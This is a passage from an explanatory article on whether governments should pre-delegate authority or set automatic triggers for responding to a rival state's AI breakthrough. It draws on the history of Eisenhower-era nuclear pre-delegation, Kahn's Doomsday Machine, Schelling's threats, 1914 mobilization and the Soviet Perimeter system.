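# Pre-delegation and automatic triggers for responding to a rival's AI breakthrough

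## What would it mean to decide in advance how to answer a rival's AI breakthrough?

Pre-delegation means authorizing subordinates in advance to take a specified action under specified conditions. An automatic trigger is a rule that starts a response when a defined event occurs, whether or not anyone is able to stop it. Both come from military planning, and the best-known case is President Eisenhower's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons. Since 2025, strategists have asked how governments should prepare for a rival's AI breakthrough, meaning an advance in another state's AI project that looks likely to give that state a large and lasting advantage.

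Suppose an intelligence agency tells a head of government that AI systems at a rival's leading laboratory now propose experiments, write the code, run the tests and train their own successors without relying on human researchers. The agency has only moderate confidence in this, and the rival has nuclear weapons. The head of government can wait for better intelligence, speed up the country's own AI project, warn the rival in private, order covert sabotage or, most drastically, order a strike on data centres. Nobody knows how long any of these options will stay open.

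In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organization RAND, raised the possibility of a technological surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead". Mitre advised thinking through the response beforehand and having plans ready.

### Why there might be little time

Strategists call the situation in the example "intelligence recursion," meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They worry that it could quickly lead to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

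Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who work at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe how that could happen in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The automated researchers would improve the software, which would allow the same chips to run more and better researchers, and the loop would repeat without anyone building a new factory.

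Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. This compares the growth in research labour with the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. Those values would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* held and nothing else slowed progress.

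Several obstacles could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if those tests must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not sustain an explosion. A single training run can take three months or more. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation. But automation is advancing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work while people supervised only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Governments therefore cannot assume that progress will be slow. Chan and colleagues conclude that progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments must prepare beforehand and activate their preparations as evidence comes in. They want governments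 to have emergency response plans and to make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research.

The deeper fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Speed alone would not justify sabotage or war. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes an often-repeated version of the claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Mitre gives the example of a cyber weapon good enough to cripple an enemy's defences in a single first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports worries that AI might cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating its missile submarines and mobile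 launchers, or by making a leak-proof missile defence possible. It also reports political scientist James Fearon's reply that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, largely side with the doubters. To have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. But they point out that leaders who believe a rival is about to gain such an advantage, even if they are wrong, may attack to prevent it and may accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so.

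Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaders would act on this belief. Policymakers without concrete evidence tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to picture the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. They expect this reluctance to weaken if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If they are right, leaders could neglect the problem for years and then have to confront it suddenly, when they are most alarmed and have the least time to think.

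### Five degrees of advance commitment

A government can settle a little beforehand or nearly everything. The examples below all apply to the case of the automated laboratory.

| Degree | Example for AI | What it removes from the decision in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Plan on the shelf | Officials have worked out several ways to slow a rival's automated research, with the likely costs of each | The work of inventing and comparing options |
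| Declared red line | The government announces that it will respond if a rival runs fully automated AI research without outside inspection | The choice to do nothing without losing face |
| Standing authority | A statute lets the defence minister approve covert cyber operations against foreign AI projects that endanger national security | The request to the legislature or head of government |
| Pre-delegation | The head of government authorizes a named commander to disrupt the project if two intelligence agencies agree that recursion has begun | The fresh order |
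| Automatic trigger | Monitoring software starts the disruption an hour after it registers certain signs, unless an official cancels | The human decision to begin |

A response plan prepared in advance is not binding, and leaders can discard it when a rival's breakthrough happens. Mitre asked Congress to support only this kind of plan.

A red line is a limit, stated or understood, and the government that sets it intends to respond if a rival crosses it. Unlike a plan, a red line has to be known to the rival, because its purpose is deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its bid for AI dominance would fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the harm from retaliation would outweigh the gains even if the bid succeeded. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states deter such bids by threatening to sabotage them, depends on rivals knowing roughly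 where these limits lie. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), they do not know this at present, and a capability gap of several months could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

A government that announces a red line still has to decide how severely to respond if a rival crosses it. For that it needs an escalation ladder, a list of responses ranked from mild to severe, such as espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical strike. It could then tie one red line to espionage and another to a physical strike.

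Standing authority and pre-delegation are easy to confuse because both let officials act without returning to the top leadership for approval. A standing authority covers a class of operations, and a senior official still decides each time whether to use it. Pre-delegation sets in advance which action may be taken, under what condition and by whom. The commander in the table has to determine only whether the two agencies agree, not whether disrupting the rival is wise, but can still hold back if they doubt the intelligence.

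An automatic trigger reduces or removes that last chance to hold back. If the attack goes ahead unless an official cancels it within an hour, an official who is asleep, cut off or unsure has in effect approved it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which two states post drone fleets along a border with standing instructions to attack when the other side crosses a red line. Each automated reply crosses another boundary and triggers the next. The scenario is invented, but it shows how fighting could escalate without any person having to conclude that attacking makes sense. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the launch of nuclear weapons, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

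Governments can also combine these arrangements in ways that the order of the table does not show. A secret pre-delegation with no declared red line saves time but deters nobody, because the rival does not know that it exists. A publicly declared red line with no plan or authority behind it may deter the rival for a while, but then leave leaders to improvise a response in public.

### The four stages of a response

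Any response has to pass through four stages:

1. **Detect.** Someone notices signs that the rival's project has changed.
2. **Assess.** Analysts work out what the signs mean and how sure they are.
3. **Authorize.** A person with the power to do so orders a response.
4. **Carry out.** Officials or armed forces execute it.

Pre-delegation mainly shortens the third step, authorization, so its benefit depends on how much of the total time authorization takes. Suppose it takes six weeks to detect the change, three weeks to assess it, five days to authorize a response and two weeks to carry it out. Perfect pre-delegation would cut the total from 82 days to 77, or about 6%. Authorization time mattered more in the nuclear case. Satellites and radar could detect a missile launch within minutes, and the missiles would land within about half an hour, so a president who took an hour to decide would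 have been too late.

For AI, the slow stages are probably the first ones, observing a rival's progress and assessing it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that observation is a bigger difficulty for MAIM than its proposers acknowledge. One reason is that developers use their most advanced systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research with no outward sign. Chan and colleagues make this point about governments and their domestic companies, and a foreign intelligence service would usually start from a worse position. Assessment is also hard. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that existing measures of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong.

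Other kinds of advance commitment affect other stages. A plan prepared in advance can shorten the fourth stage, because officials have already done some of the work. A well-drawn red line narrows the second, because analysts only have to judge whether a particular thing has happened, not whether the rival's work is dangerous. An automatic trigger removes authorization and leaves much of the assessment to whoever wrote the rule, perhaps years before and with older AI systems in mind. None of these arrangements makes detection any faster. A government needs better intelligence for that, or an agreement under which the rival lets inspectors in.

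The days spent on authorization also give a government time to check the warning. A head of government can ask how the agency knows, a foreign minister can call an ally, and a second source may contradict the first. This would expose some false alarms, in which a rival is reported to have crossed a red line but has not. A government that pre-delegates gives up part of that check.

### Kinds of escalation and attack

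Accidental escalation is escalation that no government intended, caused by error, malfunction or misreading. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and the exchange helped bring about the German campaign against British cities. In the AI case, the two agencies might mistake an unusually large but ordinary training run for intelligence recursion, leading the commander to sabotage it in good faith.

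Escalation is unauthorized when the person who acts lacks the authority to do so or exceeds it. The same commander would be escalating without authorization if they went ahead when only one agency had reached the conclusion, or if they destroyed a data centre under an order that covered only temporary disruption.

Pre-delegation makes it lawful for subordinates to take actions that once required a leader's order, so fewer of those actions count as unauthorized. It also gives more people the power to start a conflict through an honest mistake. A commander who responds to a false alarm by following every instruction correctly has broken no rule, and neither discipline nor technical locks would have stopped the attack.

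Strategists also distinguish a preventive attack, which forestalls a future threat, from a preemptive attack, which forestalls an attack that the state striking first believes is imminent. Writers on AI use the words loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states would threaten to "preemptively sabotage" dangerous projects, while the original MAIM proposal, which Hendrycks co-wrote, called the sabotage preventive. Preventive is the better word for the automated laboratory, because the rival's systems are doing research that may make an attack possible later, perhaps soon, but nobody has seen the rival preparing one.

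Evidence of missiles on the launch pad or troops at the border can support preemption, but prevention rests on forecasts. Patell and Guest identify three things a worried government might be unsure of: whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the rival is on course to get one, and whether the rival would use it to threaten other countries' survival. The agencies' finding that recursion has begun addresses only the second. If the head of government has pre-delegated the response, whoever drafted the order must have settled the other two before there was a breakthrough to examine.

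## How did nuclear pre-delegation work in the Cold War?

American officials faced the same drafting problem with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. President Eisenhower approved advance authority to use them for air defence in 1956, a broader authorization on 22 May 1957, and detailed instructions to commanders in 1959 and 1960. Historians had long known that such orders existed but had almost no documents until 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the first of them, heavily censored, in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*. Later releases have filled in much, but not all, of the text.

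### Authority to shoot down bombers

At first, nobody could use a nuclear weapon without the president's explicit permission. But Soviet bombers flew high and fast, and antiaircraft weapons were too inaccurate to hit them reliably, so defence planners turned to small nuclear warheads that could destroy a plane without a direct hit. Crews would have only a brief, hectic period in which to fire, which made the permission rule hard to keep. In February 1955, a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, advised Eisenhower to give the armed forces "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

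*Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (National Security Archive, 2010) presents historian Christopher Bright's research on these weapons, which explains why the proposal met so little resistance. The warheads were small and would explode at high altitude, so the panel expected hardly any harm to people below. It estimated that all of them together had about the explosive power of a single strategic weapon. In April 1956 Eisenhower signed the authorization, which covered air attacks on the United States, its territories and the coastal zones where aircraft had to identify themselves.

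The arrangement did not stay secret for long. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the country's air defences, told a news magazine that the president had approved the use of any available weapon against hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported it a year later. The deputy defense secretary then found that the Pentagon had withdrawn permission to discuss the subject, but its message to Partridge's command was so vague that Partridge had not thought it applied to him. The message concerned only press interviews, but a senior general had misread it in peacetime, when he had plenty of time to ask what it meant.

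### What the 1957 authorization covered

The authorization of 22 May 1957 went well beyond air defence. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, says that it also covered the use of nuclear weapons against attacks on the United States by sea, against attacks on American forces abroad by the Soviet Union, China or their allies, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the American mainland. None of these additions could take effect until the Defense Department had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved the result.

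The authority went to a small group of top officers, including the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. According to a National Security Archive (2001) summary, the secretary of defense could also order retaliation.

| Attack | What a commander could do without a fresh order | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States | Fire nuclear air-defence weapons at them | The aircraft are hostile |
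| An attack on the United States by sea | Use nuclear weapons in American territory and nearby international waters | There is no time for a presidential decision |
| A major assault on American forces abroad or at sea | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not inside the Soviet Union unless the United States is also under attack | The president cannot decide in time, and the action respects agreements with the host country |
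| A nuclear attack on the United States | Retaliate against the country responsible | The attack has definitely happened, and contact with the president is impossible |

Pre-delegated authority generally applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a lawful stand-in. This condition was met if the president was dead or out of reach, or could be reached only after it was too late to save the force under attack. Commanders therefore had to judge the urgency themselves. In a crisis abroad, they also had to make every effort to consult the president, as long as doing so was compatible with preserving their command.

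The rule for all-out retaliation was stricter. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the head of Strategic Air Command that the president would give the order unless immediate communication with the Defense Department had become impossible. They also told the commander to make sure nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or a successor again.

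Pre-delegated authority did not cover minor clashes. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 draft that already excluded small attacks and attacks on small units, limited any response to the necessary weapons and military targets, and required an immediate report to the president. The later instructions defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat to the United States or to major American forces.

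Pre-delegated authority could also cover a nuclear response to a conventional attack. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) gives the example of Soviet-led forces overrunning American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons. The American commander in Europe would have had authority to respond with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO planners already expected to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in central Europe. Burr suggests that Eisenhower could tolerate the risk because he did not believe Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.

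### Three years of redrafting

Eisenhower repeatedly sent the instructions back. At a meeting on 27 June 1958, he said that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that a fast-moving attack might require more delegation. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected because he thought the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would certify that they had shown them to nobody else.

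Dulles's department also wanted commanders to respect agreements with the countries where American forces were based, and Eisenhower accepted this. Lay noticed that the new wording weakened an earlier safeguard. The 1957 text had required the host country's consent for one type of nuclear use, but the revised text required consent only if an existing agreement did.

Lay also noted that one of the draft's examples of an attack, a single submarine trying to enter a major American harbour underwater, hardly resembled the major assault described in its definition. The draft let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay asked what would happen if a Middle Eastern country's aircraft or submarine struck American forces during a regional war. The draft also let commanders hit every part of the attacking force, including parts inside Soviet or Chinese territory.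 Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons, such defence could amount to retaliation.

Eisenhower raised similar doubts on 19 December 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He asked whether, if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also mentioned the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident that must not grow into a larger war. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, replied that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's separate instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study instead of signing it.

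The revisions went on until May 1960. Eisenhower wrote parts of the text himself, and in November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, to brief the commanders in person so that they all understood the instructions the same way. Eisenhower's position was not fully consistent, however. Another *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, from the Office of the Historian, shows that in 1958 he told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that officers had authority only for "tactical response" and could not authorize large retaliatory strikes. But the authorization he had signed in 1957 provided for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the mainland.

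### Kennedy and Johnson keep the orders

On 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower's staff secretary showed John F. Kennedy the book containing the advance authorizations. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), the secretary recalls telling Kennedy that the authorizations were of great value in ensuring that the country "could not be caught by surprise".

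Later that month, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave the opposite advice. He warned that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The commander would be acting within the orders. Kennedy nevertheless left the orders in place, and they remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

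Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, came to share Bundy's concern. In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and Johnson did. The documents do not show why McNamara's doubts had so little effect.

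Later that year the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, raised pre-delegation in his campaign, and Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised a public statement in case Eisenhower accused the administration of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. In a private summary, which the National Security Archive later obtained, Bundy told Johnson that commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles. In other cases they had to try to reach the president first.

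### Cuba, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, US leaders restricted nuclear authority they had already delegated. General John Gerhart, who ran North American air defence, was worried about a raid by Soviet bombers based in Cuba. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives, and he asked the Joint Chiefs whether those rules overrode the existing authority to use nuclear air-defence weapons. The Joint Chiefs replied that forces around Florida must stay non-nuclear unless events elsewhere showed that a wider attack was under way.

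But the air-defence forces had equipped themselves for nuclear war. Gerhart told the Joint Chiefs that most sites had no conventional warheads for the Nike-Hercules, the army's main antiaircraft missile. A general in the Pentagon war room found that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The unit on its way to Florida carried them on all 72 of its missiles, so the order was workable there. If the Joint Chiefs had wanted the same restraint nationwide, the air-defence forces would have had very few weapons they could use.

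General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, said in 1992 that the Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliyev, had been free to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. This would have closely resembled the American arrangement. Historians have since found a written order, drafted in September 1962, that would have given Pliyev this authority, but the Soviet defence minister never signed it. During the crisis, the ministry told Pliyev not to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's approval. The claim that Khrushchev had given oral permission earlier in the year is based on recollection, and nobody knows whether Pliyev would have obeyed the ban if American troops had landed.

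Both governments therefore gave their commanders less freedom when war seemed close, at least in and around Cuba. They could do so because the crisis lasted for days and their communications worked.

### How far down did the authority go?

Sub-delegation occurs when commanders pass their pre-delegated authority on to lower ranks. According to Lay, the 1957 authorization allowed this "where necessary and appropriate", but only down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. In December 1958 Eisenhower wanted a tighter rule, under which even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe would need specific presidential approval.

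Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that the authority had spread much further in the Pacific. In 1959, as a RAND analyst, he joined a team studying nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, as he recounts in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*. In *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), he said that Felt had delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet and to other commanders, who had passed it down. In a 1977 newspaper report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (Papers Past), he described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had 12 planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who in 1960 felt able to order them against targets in Russia and China.

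Parts of this account fit the documents better than others. The 1957 text allowed delegation to commanders of numbered fleets, such as the head of the Seventh Fleet, but the major was far below that level. Ellsberg reported what the major believed, which doesn't show that anyone had given him the authority. The Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary* quotes Ellsberg as writing that Felt and other commanders had Eisenhower's permission to delegate further. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's position in December 1958, although he may have given the permission in papers that are still secret.

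If Ellsberg was right about the major, the mistaken belief that a loss of contact gave an officer authority was dangerous in itself. Ellsberg also recalled that contact between Washington and the Pacific failed for part of every day, so an officer who held that belief would have had regular opportunities to act on it.

In at least one command, written orders let the commander treat silence as a sign of attack. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and to use them all to find out whether an attack had occurred. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. The Joint Chiefs required so many checks to rule out ordinary breakdowns, but the commander could not have distinguished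 a rare technical failure that defeated them all from the destruction of Washington. The same order required him to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, which left some chance of correcting a mistake.

### The always/never dilemma

Political scientist Peter Feaver's "always/never" dilemma explains why these problems were so hard to remove. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers write that political leaders insisted that nuclear weapons must always be available for use, even after a surprise attack, and must never be used by accident or without authority. Many measures that advance one of these goals undermine the other. The leaders also wanted tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over any others, which made the compromise even harder.

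At a meeting in December 1958, Eisenhower complained of an "increasing lack of control" as nuclear weapons moved to overseas bases. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal reduced control, but said that weapons kept elsewhere might not reach the commanders in time.

Pre-delegation favours "always" because an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing a president who has already given the order. Feaver and Geers think it works better than the alternatives. The officials in the legal line of succession know little about nuclear war plans and might all die together. If military command instead passed automatically to the next surviving officer, several people could each believe they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. Pre-delegation keeps legal authority with the elected president, can be as broad or narrow as the president likes, and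 costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack.

Pre-delegation makes it harder to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. A commander who can act while cut off from superiors must hold everything needed to issue a valid order. That commander could also issue an unauthorized order, and subordinates could not tell the difference. The system therefore depended on the integrity of a few officers. Feaver and Geers count up to seven who held this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

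In the 1960s, engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that make a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. The locks favour preventing unauthorised use over ensuring that a weapon can always be used when ordered. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* includes a June 1962 memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, a March 1963 paper giving the lock project the highest national priority and an August 1963 paper on locks for the Minuteman missile.

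How well the locks work with pre-delegation depends on who has the codes. If only the president has them, a commander who has lost contact cannot fire, and the advance authority is useless. If the commander has them too, the locks can still stop thieves and overconfident subordinates, so they can enforce a limit on sub-delegation. But they cannot prevent an honest mistake by the commander, which was what Bundy and McNamara feared.

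### What is still secret

The broad terms of the orders up to 1964 are well documented, but many details are not. The government has withheld whole pages of the instructions to individual commanders. In 2001, the Defense Department apparently opposed full release of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to war plans still in effect.

There is less evidence about pre-delegation after 1964. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended narrowing an existing order for a "full nuclear response", so some advance authority still existed then. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the government planned to revoke at least part of it in 1976. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst cited by the National Security Archive, found indications that it continued until at least the late 1980s. Ellsberg said in Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine* that every Cold War president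 had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed, while the White House declined to comment (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

Official descriptions now suggest that no pre-delegation is in place. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard in 2017 that no general, admiral or defense secretary has authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) also describes the decision as the president's alone. These statements may well be accurate, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because Johnson publicly denied pre-delegation a few months after renewing it. The president's sole authority also doesn't rule out pre-delegation in law. *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study of five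 nuclear powers, says that an American president may delegate that authority to subordinate officers.

### What carries over to AI

Eisenhower's instructions mostly covered responses to an attack that was already under way. A pre-delegated response to a rival's AI breakthrough would be a response to work by the rival's researchers or AI systems that had not yet harmed anyone. The closest Cold War parallel is a statement by General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, who told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The president is not known to have approved such a plan. Even LeMay's attack would have been preemptive, since the bombers would have been preparing to take off, whereas sabotaging a rival's AI research would be preventive.

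The best argument for nuclear pre-delegation also doesn't apply to an AI breakthrough. Pre-delegation protected against the death or isolation of the president, but officials could still reach the head of government while a rival automated its AI research. The other argument is speed. It was the reason for the air-defence authority of 1956, because bombers had to be stopped soon after they were detected. Even on Chan and colleagues' estimates, an intelligence explosion would take months, which is very fast for a government but leaves time for officials to meet.

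Air defence was easier to delegate for another reason. Feaver and Geers point out that a nuclear air-defence weapon fired by mistake would mostly have exploded over the United States or Canada, whereas an offensive weapon would have exploded on enemy territory and created much stronger pressure to escalate. Disrupting a foreign AI project is closer to using an offensive weapon, because the effects would fall on the rival's territory, even if the damage is far smaller. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson did not let commanders extend a fight involving American forces abroad into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself was under attack. Advance permission to sabotage a rival's laboratory would let a commander act on the rival's territory before any such attack.

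Lay questioned whether an example in the 1958 text really met the definition, whether the commander could know who was responsible, and whether a defensive action might amount to an offensive one. Anyone drafting an order about AI would have to answer nearly the same questions, with less evidence than a periscope in a harbour provides. The shortage of conventional warheads in 1962 also suggests a practical risk. Forces prepare for the response they have permission to use, so a leader who wants a milder one during a crisis may not have one ready.

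The nuclear authority also lapsed once the commander could speak to the president again. An official with pre-delegated authority over an AI response would probably never have lost contact, so the order would need some other limit, such as an expiry date or a requirement that the head of government renew it every few months. Without one, an order meant for an emergency would permanently allow the official to attack another country's research.

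## What happens when the response itself is made automatic?

Under Eisenhower's instructions, an officer still had to decide to fire. A government can also arrange for the response to begin by itself, usually to make a threat more credible. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) pointed out that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the person who made them. A state that threatens to attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project has this problem. Once the rival has gone ahead, an attack would risk war and might not undo the advance, so the rival may expect the state to back down. The state could not back down if the attack started without anyone's further consent.

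### The Doomsday Machine and threats left to chance

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, took this reasoning to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, built only to destroy all human life. It would be buried deep underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States, and would go off if five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Because the president would have no say in the response, a Soviet leader could not hope that the president would lose his nerve.

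According to Wohlstetter's (2010) summary in *Herman Kahn*, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. His hypothetical Doomsday Machine meets most of these criteria, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, or if the programmers had made a mistake, everyone would die before anyone could intervene. He thought Western governments would accept a weaker deterrent rather than own one whose malfunction could kill one or two billion people. He also objected to giving leaders control of the device, because a few individuals would then hold that power over the whole world.

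A variant, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine," is closer to the red lines that strategists discuss for AI. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts, and a computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The lists would almost certainly conflict, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side's machine.

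In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) sought a way to make threats credible without making disaster certain. In his "threat that leaves something to chance," a state takes a step, such as entering a limited war, that might lead to a larger war even if neither side wants one. The rival cannot rely on the state's good sense to prevent this, because the outcome is partly outside the state's control. A state that threatens certain war must fight or lose credibility if the rival goes ahead. If it threatens a one-in-twenty risk of war instead, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding the war.

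Schelling illustrated this with a black box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner cannot stop it until the rival complies. The danger starts immediately, so the daily chance has to be small enough to give the rival time to comply. But the risk accumulates, so if the chance of disaster is *p* each week, the chance within *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a week, a figure Schelling used as an illustration, it reaches about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. If a rival stopped its automated AI research but could not prove that it had, it would remain exposed to this growing risk.

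Schelling's threat works only if the danger is real. He compared it to rocking a boat, which frightens the other passenger only if the boat might tip over. False alarms, panic and misuse of authority, which governments normally try to prevent, make the threat believable. A government that relies on it deliberately accepts some risk of accidental escalation.

### Mobilization in 1914

On 30 July 1914, two days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II ordered the whole Russian army to mobilize. Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop, then mobilized and declared war on 1 August. German planners expected to fight France and Russia together, and meant to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready. Other armies could mobilize and wait at the border, but the German plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, so German mobilization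 led almost directly to an invasion.

Historians disagree about how far the plans forced the decision. A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable". Political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) blamed a "cult of the offensive". Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, in what the German chancellor called a "brief storm". This belief made waiting seem dangerous and gave each government a reason to mobilize before its neighbours.

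Historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the leaders had not lost control, since those in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that general mobilization probably meant war and went ahead anyway. Jervis and Trachtenberg returned to the question in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). John Röhl, the Kaiser's biographer, puts most of the blame on deliberate choices by German leaders. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion between Röhl and two other historians, notes that governments had managed earlier Balkan crises without a general war, which also counts against the timetable theory.

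Two episodes suggest that leaders could still interrupt the plans, but had difficulty changing them. On 29 July, the Tsar cancelled an order for general mobilization after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II. The next day, his ministers and generals persuaded him to restore it, arguing that mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt a later general mobilization. On 1 August, the Kaiser wrongly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and wanted to send the army east instead of west. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise such a move. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment the year before, so the Kaiser lacked the alternative he wanted. He halted the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours, though a small unit had already crossed the border.

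### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone authorized to order retaliation. American presidents had used pre-delegation to deal with this danger, but Blair (2014) writes that the Soviets avoided it because their political culture was built on central control. Instead they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand," to automate at least part of the retaliation.

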